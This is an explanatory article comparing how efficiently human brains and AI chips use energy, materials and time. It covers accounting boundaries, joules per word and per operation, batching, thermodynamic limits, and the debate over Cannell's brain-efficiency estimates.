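# Are Humans More Resource-Efficient than Machines? Energy, Materials, Repair and the Speed of Software Improvement

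## What does it mean to say that people or machines use fewer resources?

The resource efficiency of a person or a machine is the amount of useful work it does for the energy, materials and time it uses. Comparing the two became a practical matter once computer programs could write, translate and program. Most comparisons start from the fact that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a light bulb uses. *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power* (Riaz, 2026) gives the popular version, in which 20 watts are enough for a brain to read a page and follow its meaning, while AI can need "vast computing infrastructure" to reproduce a small part of that.

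On 20 February 2026, at the time of the India AI Impact Summit, the newspaper group The Indian Express interviewed Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, on stage in New Delhi. According to *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026), Anant Goenka, the group's executive director, raised the claim that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as charging a smartphone several times. Altman gave the much-quoted reply that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which he said includes twenty years of life and food, and before that the evolution of the hundred billion people who have ever lived. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he would instead compare the energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question once it is trained with the energy a person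 uses to answer the same question. By that measure, he thought, AI has "probably" caught up already.

Many critics of Altman's remark objected to comparing people with machines rather than to the arithmetic. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman: Know What Else Used a Lot of Energy?* reports that social media users called the remark "dystopian". Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings. The blog post One Foot Tsunami's *More Robotic Than the Robots* (2026) replied that "training humans" is "rather the point of our existence", which makes it odd to count a childhood as an input to production. Matteo Wong, a staff writer at The Atlantic, shared the distaste in *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) and added two factual objections, that a brain uses far less energy than even an efficient model does on a simple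 query and that the real concern about AI is its contribution to climate change. Graham Barlow, in TechRadar's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT water use claims are 'completely untrue'*, also thought that new demand was the real issue, and complained that Altman had compared the energy a human uses in a lifetime with the energy used for a single AI response.

That last complaint is mistaken, because Altman compared a human's upbringing with a model's training, and a human's answer with a model's answer. Futurism quotes him as calling it "unfair" to compare a model's training with what a human spends on "one inference query", and he was right about that. His appeal to evolution is weaker. ChatGPT learned from text that people wrote, so the long history that produced people who could write also contributed to the model, and counting it only for humans is one-sided. Altman and Wong contradict each other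 on whether AI has caught up, and neither shows any calculations. Settling that question requires measurements on matched tasks.

Whichever side is right, the concern about climate remains, because efficiency is measured per task while emissions depend on the total energy used. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the energy used by the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, fell 33-fold in a year. But *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites a forecast that data centres worldwide will use about a quarter more electricity in 2026 than in 2025.

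### Energy, power and the commonest mistake

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second. Electricity meters measure energy in watt-hours. A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, the energy used at a rate of one watt for an hour, so a brain running at 20 watts uses 20 watt-hours every hour.

The language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. These numbers, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Olin-Ammentorp's *More than MACs* (2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, gives the example of ten billion weights, which fill 10 gigabytes at one byte each. Training sets the weights and, according to Olin-Ammentorp, uses millions or billions of watt-hours. Inference means running the trained model to get an answer. It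 uses 0.24 watt-hours for the median Gemini text prompt, and each new prompt uses energy again.

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A model that uses all its weights needs about two FLOPs per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so a model with ten billion weights needs about 20 billion FLOPs per token.

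The most common mistake in this debate is to compare the energy used to train a model with the power of a waking brain. It appears in scientific papers as well as newspapers. *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing* (2025), a paper on molecular motors, puts the energy used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the scale of gigawatt-hours (billions of watt-hours), then compares it with the brain's 20 watts. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) begin *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* in the same way, comparing megawatt-hours with 20 watts and concluding that the brain is "orders of magnitude more efficient".

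But a megawatt-hour is an amount and a watt is a rate. One cannot be larger than the other, any more than a distance can be larger than a speed. To turn the brain's 20 watts into an amount of energy, somebody has to say for how long, and the result depends entirely on whether the answer is an afternoon or a childhood. Picking a duration repairs the units and still leaves a mismatch of stages, because training is the model's schooling, whereas the adult brain in the comparison has its schooling behind it. (Takahashi and Hayashi know that such figures need care. In their very next paragraph they insist that comparisons mean something only under an explicit boundary and explicit cost conventions.)

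Comparing power with power does not solve the problem either. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws hundreds of watts, while the brain draws 20. Olin-Ammentorp objects that this ignores how much work each does in that time, and the chip may be writing answers for many people at once. A comparison needs to divide energy by output, with the same kind of output on both sides.

### What to count

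Even then, the result depends on four choices: where to draw the accounting boundary (which resource use to count), whether to measure average or marginal resource use, what to treat as one unit of output, and whether to include learning.

| Choice | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary: narrow | Brain | Chips that do the arithmetic |
| Boundary: wider | Whole body | Data centre, with idle machines and cooling |
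| Boundary: widest | Household and food supply | Supply chain, including the making of the chips |
| Average cost | A share of all that the person consumes | A share of training, spare capacity and hardware |
| Marginal cost | Extra food for one more task | Extra electricity for one more request |
| Output: operation | Synaptic operation (one signal through one connection between neurons) | FLOP |
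| Output: word | Word | Token or two |
| Output: finished task | A report, a repaired program | The same report, the same program |
| Learning | Nothing, or upbringing and schooling | Nothing, or the training of the model |

The choice of what to count can by itself change a figure considerably. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median Gemini prompt used 0.10 watt-hours when they counted only the active AI chips, and 0.24 when they also counted the processors and memory around those chips, the idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the building's cooling and power conversion. Part of this gap arises because the narrower method also samples busy machines in Google's most efficient data centres, which puts the AI chips at 0.10 rather than the 0.14 they account for in the broader method. If the chips are put at 0.14 in both cases, counting the other equipment multiplies the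 figure by about 1.7.

Even the broad figure leaves out training and everything outside the data centre, including the user's phone or laptop and the networks that connect it. Published figures also seldom include hardware manufacturing. Of the 132 energy estimates in TokWatt, Bahi's database, none that gives a figure per task includes it. The omission can matter. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing* (2025) quotes training emissions of 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent on a narrow count and 50.5 tonnes on a broader count that includes manufacturing.

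A human brain uses 20 watts, and the whole body uses about 100. Olin-Ammentorp uses both numbers in one paper, the brain's for speaking and the body's for learning, because the entire body may help gather the signals a person learns from. That is defensible, but one could argue for using the body's figure for speaking too, since speaking requires lungs. The count could also include the household, since most workers have a home. A German household uses some 3,000 to 3,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*. An advocate of either side can therefore win by counting more of the other side's surroundings, for example by comparing a brain alone with a data centre, or a chip alone with a heated flat.

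Whether the flat belongs in the account at all is a question about average and marginal cost. Average cost shares out the whole expense over all the output. Marginal cost is only what one more task adds. Data centres show the difference neatly, because a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory before it can use them, and it can serve a whole batch of requests with one fetch. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token, for a batch of *b* requests, as

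(*mb* + *k*) / *b*

where *k* is the fixed energy of moving the weights and *m* is what each request adds. A lone user bears all of *k*. In a large batch the average sinks towards *m*, which is the marginal cost. Companies do not always publish the same one of the two: the French developer Mistral AI, as Elsworth and colleagues note, reports a "marginal impact" of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token response.

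The gap between marginal and average energy use is wider still for people. The brain's consumption stays almost constant from rest to hard thought, according to *The Demon Hidden Behind Life's Ultra-Energy-Efficient Information Processing*, so asking a colleague who is already at the next desk one more question uses almost no extra energy. The average view counts all the energy she uses while answering, at 20 watts for her brain or 100 for her whole body. Olin-Ammentorp takes this view and argues that the energy needed to keep the body stable should be counted because it is not "optional". Takahashi and Hayashi treat total and incremental energy as separate reporting conventions. The right figure depends on the decision. Somebody deciding whom to ask this afternoon needs the marginal figure, while somebody planning a department for the next ten years needs something closer to the average.

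One Foot Tsunami's objection to Altman fits here too. Parents do not raise a child in order to get questions answered. She would have eaten the same food whether or not she ever answered one, so the additional resources used for her answer include none of it. A model's training is likewise already finished when someone sends the next prompt. The two cases differ at scale, because companies train models and build data centres in the expectation of billions of prompts, even though no single prompt causes them to do so. Training and construction therefore count among the resources the AI industry uses to answer questions, whereas childhood does not count among those humanity uses to answer them. Barlow's point about new demand is strongest when put in these terms.

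The unit of output causes as much confusion as the boundary. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the research, lists 24 studies that report energy per token and 18 that report it per request, with some in both groups. The two can point in opposite directions, since a model that is frugal with each token may write a great many of them. Bahi's reference values give the scale:

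- 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer
- 4.7 for an answer from a reasoning model, which writes out long hidden working first
- 150 for one task that a user hands to a coding agent, a program that calls the model again and again until the job is done

The chat figure is more reliable than the reasoning and agent figures. Published estimates for a short answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 watt-hours, but the five for a big provider's standard model, or a generic system of that size, agree within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure is based almost entirely on one modelling study, and the agent figure on one analyst's own usage logs.

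People and machines can be compared by the resources they use per finished task, per word or per operation. The finished task is closest to what people want, but it is the hardest unit to use because the two results have to be equally good. Operations are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of usefulness because a synapse passing a signal and a chip multiplying two numbers may contribute quite different amounts to an answer. Words fall somewhere between tasks and operations.

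The last choice is whether to count the energy used for learning. Bahi and Elsworth and colleagues leave it out for machines, just as people who quote the brain's 20 watts leave it out for humans. Including it means comparing the energy used in a twenty-year upbringing with the energy used in a training run, then dividing each by the work that results.

### Two claims that can both be true

People who say that humans are more efficient usually mean that humans take fewer resources to run and maintain. A brain runs on 20 watts, and a body uses food both for energy and to repair itself. Those who favor machines usually reply that software does not have to start from zero. A model's weights are stored in a file that its owner can copy and train further, while every person has to learn from infancy.

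These claims concern different parts of one sum. Let *L* be the energy that learning took, *N* the number of tasks that share it, and *r* the energy of running and maintaining the worker for the length of one task. The average cost of a task is then

*L* / *N* + *r*

The case for people rests mostly on *r*, while the case for software rests on *L* and *N*. One training run serves every copy of a model, so *N* can reach the billions, whereas a person's schooling serves one career. A successor that begins from existing weights may also need a smaller *L* of its own. But these advantages don't determine *r* for a machine. A program that acquired all its predecessor's skills in minutes could still run on hardware that uses more power than a person doing the same job, and it could need technicians too. Likewise, even the most efficient brain would still need resources to learn to read.

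The result of this comparison can change over time, because *r* has been falling fast for machines but stays nearly constant from one human generation to the next. Someone who correctly finds that people use fewer resources than machines for a given task this year may find the opposite next year.

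## How much computing do a brain and a chip get from each joule?

The brain runs on glucose, a sugar in the blood. A young adult's brain uses about 77 milligrams of it a minute, according to Lennie (2003) in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*. Burning glucose at that rate releases roughly 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. Some estimates are lower, such as the 12 watts given in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023). The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) in *The metabolic costs of cognition*.

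Deliberate thought uses very little of this energy. Jamadar and colleagues reviewed studies of the brain's fuel use and concluded that a demanding task raises it by only about 5%, or one watt, above rest. The rise can be much larger in a single region. Lennie notes that glucose use in the visual cortex increases by about half when people go from darkness to watching a flickering pattern. But other regions become less active at the same time, so the brain's total use barely changes.

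A resting brain still regulates breathing, temperature and blood sugar, and it wanders through memories and plans. Jordan Theriault, a neuroscientist at Northeastern University, says in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* that most of the brain's energy goes on managing the body and coping with its surroundings. Dividing the energy used by a 20-watt brain by the number of words a person speaks therefore overstates the energy used for speech, because the total includes functions such as regulating breathing.

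Much of the brain's energy goes on pumping charged atoms across cell membranes. This pumping maintains a voltage in each neuron, the brain's signalling cell. When a neuron fires, an electrical pulse (a spike) runs down a long fibre to its synapses, where it can release chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. The pumps then have to restore the balance. According to figures from Jamadar and colleagues, signalling takes about 70% of the energy used in grey matter, which holds the cell bodies and their local connections. In white matter, which consists mainly of long fibres, signalling takes 18%, and most of the rest goes on holding the voltage steady.

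Levy and Calvert (2020), in *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, tried to separate the energy neurons use to compute from the energy they use to communicate. They put computation in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.2 watts, and long-distance communication at over twenty times that. In the revised audit they published in 2021, computation fell to about 0.1 watts and communication came to 3.5 watts, a ratio of 35. (Both are watts of ATP, the molecule cells make from glucose to power their pumps. Cells lose some of the glucose's energy as heat in making it, so these figures are not simple slices of the 20 watts.)

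These energy budgets are estimates from models, because nobody can measure the energy used at every synapse. Lennie, who scaled up a budget for a rat's neuron, attributed only 13% of the cortex's energy to spikes and their effects, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 70% for signalling in grey matter. The figure of a tenth of a watt also needs caution, because it halved between drafts. Both drafts found that communication uses far more energy than computation, and chips have a similar problem.

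### Signals per joule

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's operations per joule by treating each signal that arrives at a synapse as one operation, comparable to one multiplication in an artificial network. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.7 times a second. That makes 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. Dividing by 20 joules a second gives

3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule.

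Engineers usually write this as trillions of operations per second per watt, which is the same quantity.

The estimate depends on the firing rate, which is uncertain. Quanta Magazine gives an average of 4 spikes a second, nearly six times Olin-Ammentorp's rate. But it also reports that a synapse releases its chemicals only 20% of the time when a spike arrives, which leaves 0.8 signals a second getting across, close to Olin-Ammentorp's figure. Lennie instead calculated how many spikes the cortex has energy for after upkeep, and got 0.16 a second for each neuron, or 0.94 with the assumptions stretched to lower the energy per spike. In Lennie's account the cortex has about 330 trillion synapses and uses 44% of the brain's energy, so 0.16 spikes a second is about 6 trillion arriving signals per joule. If half of those fail to release anything, as the same account assumes, 3 trillion remain. The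 three calculations start from very different firing rates but all give between a few trillion and a few tens of trillions of signals per joule.

Chips need to be sorted by number format before they are compared with the brain. A chip can store a number in 32 or 16 bits, or more coarsely in 8 or 4, and multiplying coarser numbers takes much less energy. In the survey of 170 AI chips that Olin-Ammentorp uses, most fall below 3.5 trillion operations per joule, the bottom of the brain's range. The chips that approach or exceed that figure tend to use 4-bit and 8-bit whole numbers. These chips may be the fairer comparison, since the strength of a biological synapse seems to carry only about 4.7 bits. Olin-Ammentorp extends the trend and suggests that within the next decade a digital multiplication could need no more energy than a synaptic operation.

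Those figures are for chips doing only arithmetic, and running a whole language model takes more energy per operation. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of 46 AI models on two Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200. In ordinary conversation on a B200, with 16-bit numbers, Qwen 3 32B, an open language model with about 32 billion weights, used 0.151 joules per token at its largest batch size. At two FLOPs per weight, each token takes about 64 billion FLOPs, so the chip delivered roughly 0.42 trillion FLOPs per joule. The true figure is a little higher, because this estimate leaves out the work of processing the prompt and relating each new token to earlier ones. By this measure, the brain gets 8 to 80 times as many operations from a joule as the chip does.

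Using less precise numbers saves less energy in practice than one would expect. When Chung and colleagues compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models, the 8-bit versions used a median of 11% less energy when the chips served 65 to 256 requests at once. With only 8 to 16 requests, they used 30% more, partly because converting numbers between formats adds work.

Fetching numbers from memory takes far more energy than adding them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) quotes an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, some 64,000 times as much. At those rates, a circuit could do 50 trillion additions per joule if it already had the numbers, but fewer than a billion if it had to fetch every pair from memory.

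### The million-fold claim

Popular accounts often put the brain's advantage far higher than a factor of 80. According to *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) blog post by Advait Madhavan, the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second on 20 watts, while Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, needs 20 megawatts for the same number. These figures imply a millionfold advantage for the brain.

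Frontier's 10¹⁸ operations per second was measured, but the same figure for the brain is an assumption. Because the two figures are equal, the efficiency ratio is just Frontier's 20 megawatts divided by the brain's 20 watts, or a million. When a reader asked in the comments how anybody had measured the brain's figure, Madhavan replied that published estimates run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ and that the calculations are "back of the envelope". At 10¹⁵, the brain's advantage falls from a million to a thousand. Frontier is also a strange choice for the comparison, because its score counts the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need and neural networks mostly don't.

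Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, also say that the brain uses over a million times less power than the largest supercomputer. That is true, but it again compares only power. They concede that the brain's efficiency per operation may stay unknown until someone establishes a biological equivalent of the FLOP.

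Joseph Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing much more carefully in a 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how many FLOPs a second would be enough to match a brain at its tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough, and thought it unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10²¹ would be needed. The table divides these estimates by the brain's 20 watts and compares them with the 0.42 trillion FLOPs per joule of the B200 running Qwen.

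| Estimate | Brain's operations per second | Per joule | Multiple of the B200's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10¹³ | 0.5 trillion | about 1 |
| Olin-Ammentorp, low end | 7 × 10¹³ | 3.5 trillion | 8 |
| Olin-Ammentorp, high end | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 35 trillion | 80 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 50 trillion | 120 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10¹⁷ | 5,000 trillion | 12,000 |
| NIST | 10¹⁸ | 50,000 trillion | 120,000 |

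For the same energy figures, the brain's estimated advantage per operation can therefore range from none to a factor of 120,000, depending on how much computing a synapse is assumed to do.

There are decent reasons to count a signal at a synapse as more than one multiplication. In an artificial network, a connection multiplies its input by a weight, and the receiving unit adds up the results and applies a simple function. A synapse does more, as Chiel and colleagues describe. Its strength shifts over tens of milliseconds, which lets it pass some rhythms and block others. Some of the chemicals it releases drift away and affect neurons it has no connection to. Neurons also have branches, called dendrites, that combine signals locally before they reach the cell body, so a single neuron can process inputs at many places in parallel. Reproducing all this on a chip would take many FLOPs for each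 signal.

It is unclear how many. Chiel and colleagues cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation used as its benchmark the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. But the energy needed to simulate a mechanism is a poor guide to the energy needed to do its job. A pocket calculator does long division on almost no power, while simulating the neurons of a schoolchild doing the same division would take a supercomputer. Carlsmith asked what it takes to do the brain's job, and the case for lower numbers seemed to him stronger than the case for higher ones. Even that question may be badly posed, since *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* warns that giving nervous systems a FLOP rating could be a "mismeasurement".

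### Joules per word

Energy per word is easier to compare. People talk at a median of about 200 words a minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds, so a brain running on 20 watts uses 6 joules per word. At 100 words a minute it uses 12 joules, and at 300 it uses 4. Olin-Ammentorp compares this with 12 language models, counting two tokens as a word and using public measurements described in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The models use distinctly less energy per word than people do.

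Qwen 3 32B uses 0.151 joules per token, or 0.30 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure. That counts only the AI chip. AI chips account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power, according to Chung and colleagues, so the total is between 0.43 and 0.60 joules per word, still a tenth of the human figure or less. A much larger Qwen model, with 235 billion weights, used as little as about 0.4 joules per token on four B200s, or 0.8 joules per word for the chips alone.

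The human figure moves with the accounting too:

- Counting the whole body, at 100 watts, raises it to 30 joules per word.
- A writer who composes ten words a minute instead of chatting uses 120 joules per word, for the brain alone.
- Counting only the extra watt that a demanding task adds lowers it to 0.3 joules per spoken word, which happens to be what the chip uses.

If we count only the marginal energy a person uses, the person and the chip are therefore about equal. This comparison slightly favors the person, because the chip's 0.3 joules include the power it would use even when idle.

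A language model also generates text that the user doesn't read. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen, with its reasoning mode on, generated an average of 7,035 tokens to solve a problem, compared with 627 for a conversational reply, and used twice as much energy per token. People also think before they speak, and a comparison of finished tasks would count the energy used for thinking by both people and machines.

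On the synapse estimate, the brain performs 8 to 80 times as many operations per joule as the chip, but it uses 20 times as much energy per word because each word involves far more operations. The brain performs 21 to 210 trillion synaptic operations on 6 joules, while Qwen's two tokens take about 128 billion FLOPs, which is 160 to 1,600 times fewer. Some of the brain's extra operations are for seeing, listening and staying upright during the same 0.3 seconds. Others may help it choose a better word, but counting operations cannot separate these uses.

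### Why chips serve many people at once

The low figures for machines hold only when the machines are busy. Qwen's weights fill 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 50 megabytes of fast cache near its arithmetic circuits, so nearly all of a large model has to sit in slower memory. The chip reads the weights from that memory each time it produces a token, but if it handles requests in a batch, each read produces one token for every request.

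Olin-Ammentorp's formula for energy per token is (*mb* + *k*) / *b*, where *b* is the batch size, *k* is the energy used to move the weights, and *m* is the energy each request adds. Qwen used 0.209 joules per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 at 512. Fitting the formula to these two measurements gives a *k* of about 9.9 joules and an *m* of about 0.13 joules.

| Requests in the batch | Joules per token | Joules per word |
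|---|---|---|
| 1 (calculated) | 10.0 | 20 |
| 4 (calculated) | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 16 (calculated) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 128 (measured) | 0.209 | 0.42 |
| 512 (measured) | 0.151 | 0.30 |

A chip serving one user would use about 20 joules per word, more than three times what a talking person's brain uses, and would match the brain at about four users. The calculated rows extrapolate far beyond the measurements, so the figure for one user could easily be off by a factor of two. Olin-Ammentorp is more cautious and says that it takes a dozen or more independent users to share the energy used to move data.

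The ML.ENERGY measurements cover only the period when the batch is full, to represent a well-used commercial service. A half-empty server produces less output per joule. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) notes more generally that the same cluster of AI machines can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how its operators configure and use it.

Operators cannot enlarge batches indefinitely, either. Everyone in a larger batch waits longer for each token, and each conversation needs its own memory for the text so far. Qwen's long reasoning answers used so much memory that only 128 fitted on the chip at once, instead of 512. When memory limits the batch, adding hardware can save energy. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, one H100 could serve only 64 requests at a time, but two could serve 2,048, and the lowest energy per token that Chung and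 colleagues could reach fell by 68%.

A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. A person can therefore answer a single questioner immediately for the usual 6 joules a word. Most of the brain's energy use is fixed, since it uses 95% as much at rest, but it can't spread that energy over hundreds of separate conversations because it can manage only about one at a time.

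### Memory

Storing synaptic strengths where it uses them also lets the brain hold a great many. Olin-Ammentorp multiplies the 4.7 bits per synapse, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths, by the number of synapses to get 59 to 590 terabytes. That is about 200 to 2,000 times the 288 gigabytes of the largest memory among the 170 AI chips in the survey.

About 200 of the largest chips, linked together in a data centre, would reach the lower estimate. That estimate is also only of capacity, and nobody knows how much of the capacity holds anything useful. On the other hand, the 4.7 bits are based only on the physical shape of the synapse's receiving side and leave out other factors, such as how reliably the synapse releases its chemicals.

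Running a model of that size would be a bigger problem than storing it. If a model had one weight for every synapse and used all of them for every token, a chip working at the B200's measured rate would need 470 to 4,700 joules per token, while the brain uses 3 joules for half a word. The brain can run that many synapses on so little energy because most of its neurons are silent at any moment, with each firing about 0.7 times a second.

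AI developers use a version of the same trick in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the weights. Qwen 3 30B A3B has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them per token, roughly a tenth of what Qwen 3 32B uses, but its energy per token on problem-solving was only 3.56 times lower. Chung and colleagues note that the total number of weights still affects energy use, since all of them have to fit in memory.

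## How close are brains and chips to the physical limits?

Physics sets a minimum on the heat a computer releases when it erases information, whether the computer consists of silicon or of cells. That gives brains and chips a common yardstick. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the minimum in 1961, and the argument for it takes four steps:

1. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit may be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the cell in one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before.
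2. The entropy of a thing with *W* equally likely states is *k* ln *W*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure takes *W* from 2 to 1, so the cell's entropy falls by *k* ln 2.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least *k* ln 2.
4. Heat *Q* flowing into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*. So *Q* is at least *kT* ln 2.

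At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* says that short versions of the argument leave "entropy" vague. Here it measures uncertainty about the memory cell's state, which is why the limit applies only to bits the machine has no other record of. Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, describes the first measurement of the heat released by erasing a bit. Physicists used a laser to hold a tiny bead in a trap with two resting places and tracked the bead as it flipped between them.

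If a brain uses 20 watts to perform 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, each operation uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 70 million times the limit for one bit. The range of signal counts in the previous section gives 10 to 95 million. The B200 chip running Qwen used about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP, or 800 million times the limit. Both comparisons overstate the waste because they compare the energy of a whole operation with the limit for a single bit.

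Calculating the gap per token creates a worse problem, because the physical minimum covers erasing a finished token, while nearly all the energy goes into choosing it. The resulting multiples are therefore a poor guide to the room for improvement. Researchers described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, treated a token as 12 bits, which gave a minimum of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and found that AI chips use about 50 quintillion times more. With Qwen's measured 0.151 joules per token, the multiple is about 4 quintillion. A talking person's brain uses 3 joules for half a word, which is about 90 quintillion times the minimum.

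### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell (2022) argued in *Brain Efficiency* that hardly any of this factor of 70 million is usable room for improvement, and that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do. His argument has three parts.

A reliable bit takes more energy than the minimum because the random motion of atoms can flip it. The chance of a flip falls as e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. At the minimum energy, the bit is wrong about half the time. Cannell uses a figure of one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) for a highly reliable bit, which is about 50 times the minimum and brings the chance of a flip below one in 10¹⁶.

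Synapses also use graded signals, which need many particles. The random variation in a stream of *N* particles is about √*N*, so distinguishing 256 levels (8 bits) takes roughly 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell estimates 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt for the whole brain.

The last part is wiring. Cannell models a wire or nerve fibre as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which copies a bit from its neighbour and erases its previous one. At one electronvolt per tile, moving a bit one millimetre takes on the order of 100 femtojoules. If the brain's fibres carry 10 bits a second on average, signalling needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.

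The total is 0.2 to 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. At the more usual figure of 20 watts, the brain would use 10 to 100 times that total.

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel invited readers of the forum LessWrong to look for mistakes in Cannell's work. Cannell offered to match the prize.

### Reliability and precision

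A commenter using the name DaemonicSigil disputed the factor of 50, arguing that a bit needs a high barrier only while its value must be preserved. Before erasing the bit, the machine can lower the barrier, let the particle wander, and then push it slowly to one side. In DaemonicSigil's simulation, this erased a bit for about 0.8 *kT* with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. The erasure took about 1,200 times as long as a particle typically needs to hop between states, and the simulation left out the energy used by the machinery that moves the barrier.

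The factor of 50 is a fair description of ordinary chips, which throw away a bit's whole energy when they erase it, but it is not a law of physics. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) likewise estimate, in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, that reliability adds a factor of 10 to 100 for CMOS, the standard type of chip.

Cannell was disputing the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that the brain is a million times short of the thermodynamic limit, and Yudkowsky objected to Cannell's result as a whole. Each spike releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules at a synapse and lets thousands of ions flow through a membrane, and the cell then has to pump them all back. Yudkowsky asked how that could be within even a factor of a thousand of the limit. Cannell replied that the large numbers provide precision, and that a synapse also stores its own strength and adjusts it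 during learning. Doing all this digitally would take 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more.

Cannell's minimum for the synapses therefore depends heavily on how precise a synapse is. At Olin-Ammentorp's 4.7 bits, a synapse would need only about 700 particles, and the minimum would fall roughly a hundredfold. Cannell argues that the larger, more precise synapses account for most of the energy and that learning requires finer adjustments than use does. This is reasonable, but Cannell's 8 bits is still an assumption.

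Another commenter's objection seems harder to answer. A machine might do the brain's job with far less energy than it takes to do everything that synapses do, just as a pocket calculator does arithmetic with far less energy than a schoolchild. Cannell replied that how well the brain uses its synapses is a software question, outside the scope of the hardware claim. That concedes a lot, because even if all its numbers are right, the argument gives only a minimum energy for running a brain's synapses and leaves open whether intelligence needs so many.

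### Wires

The longest dispute was about wiring. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, started from the textbook account, in which a wire and the conductors around it form an unwanted capacitor. Charging and discharging it takes

½*CV*²

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, since at lower voltages heat pushes too many electrons over the barrier. A signal on a wire needs only about 0.3 millivolts to stand clear of the noise. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both because that is easy to build, and since the energy rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use about three million times more than they need.

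Byrnes listed some ways around this, such as a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or mechanical switches that work at low voltage. All seemed sound in principle, but none was ready for use.

Byrnes also rejected the tile model, arguing that the voltage rises and falls at almost the same moment all along a short wire, so the wire holds one bit and there is no chain of copies to erase. Cannell answered that the model predicts the energy use of real wires rather well, which would be an odd coincidence if it were wrong. He promised to change his mind if anyone found a conventional wire that used less than 2 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

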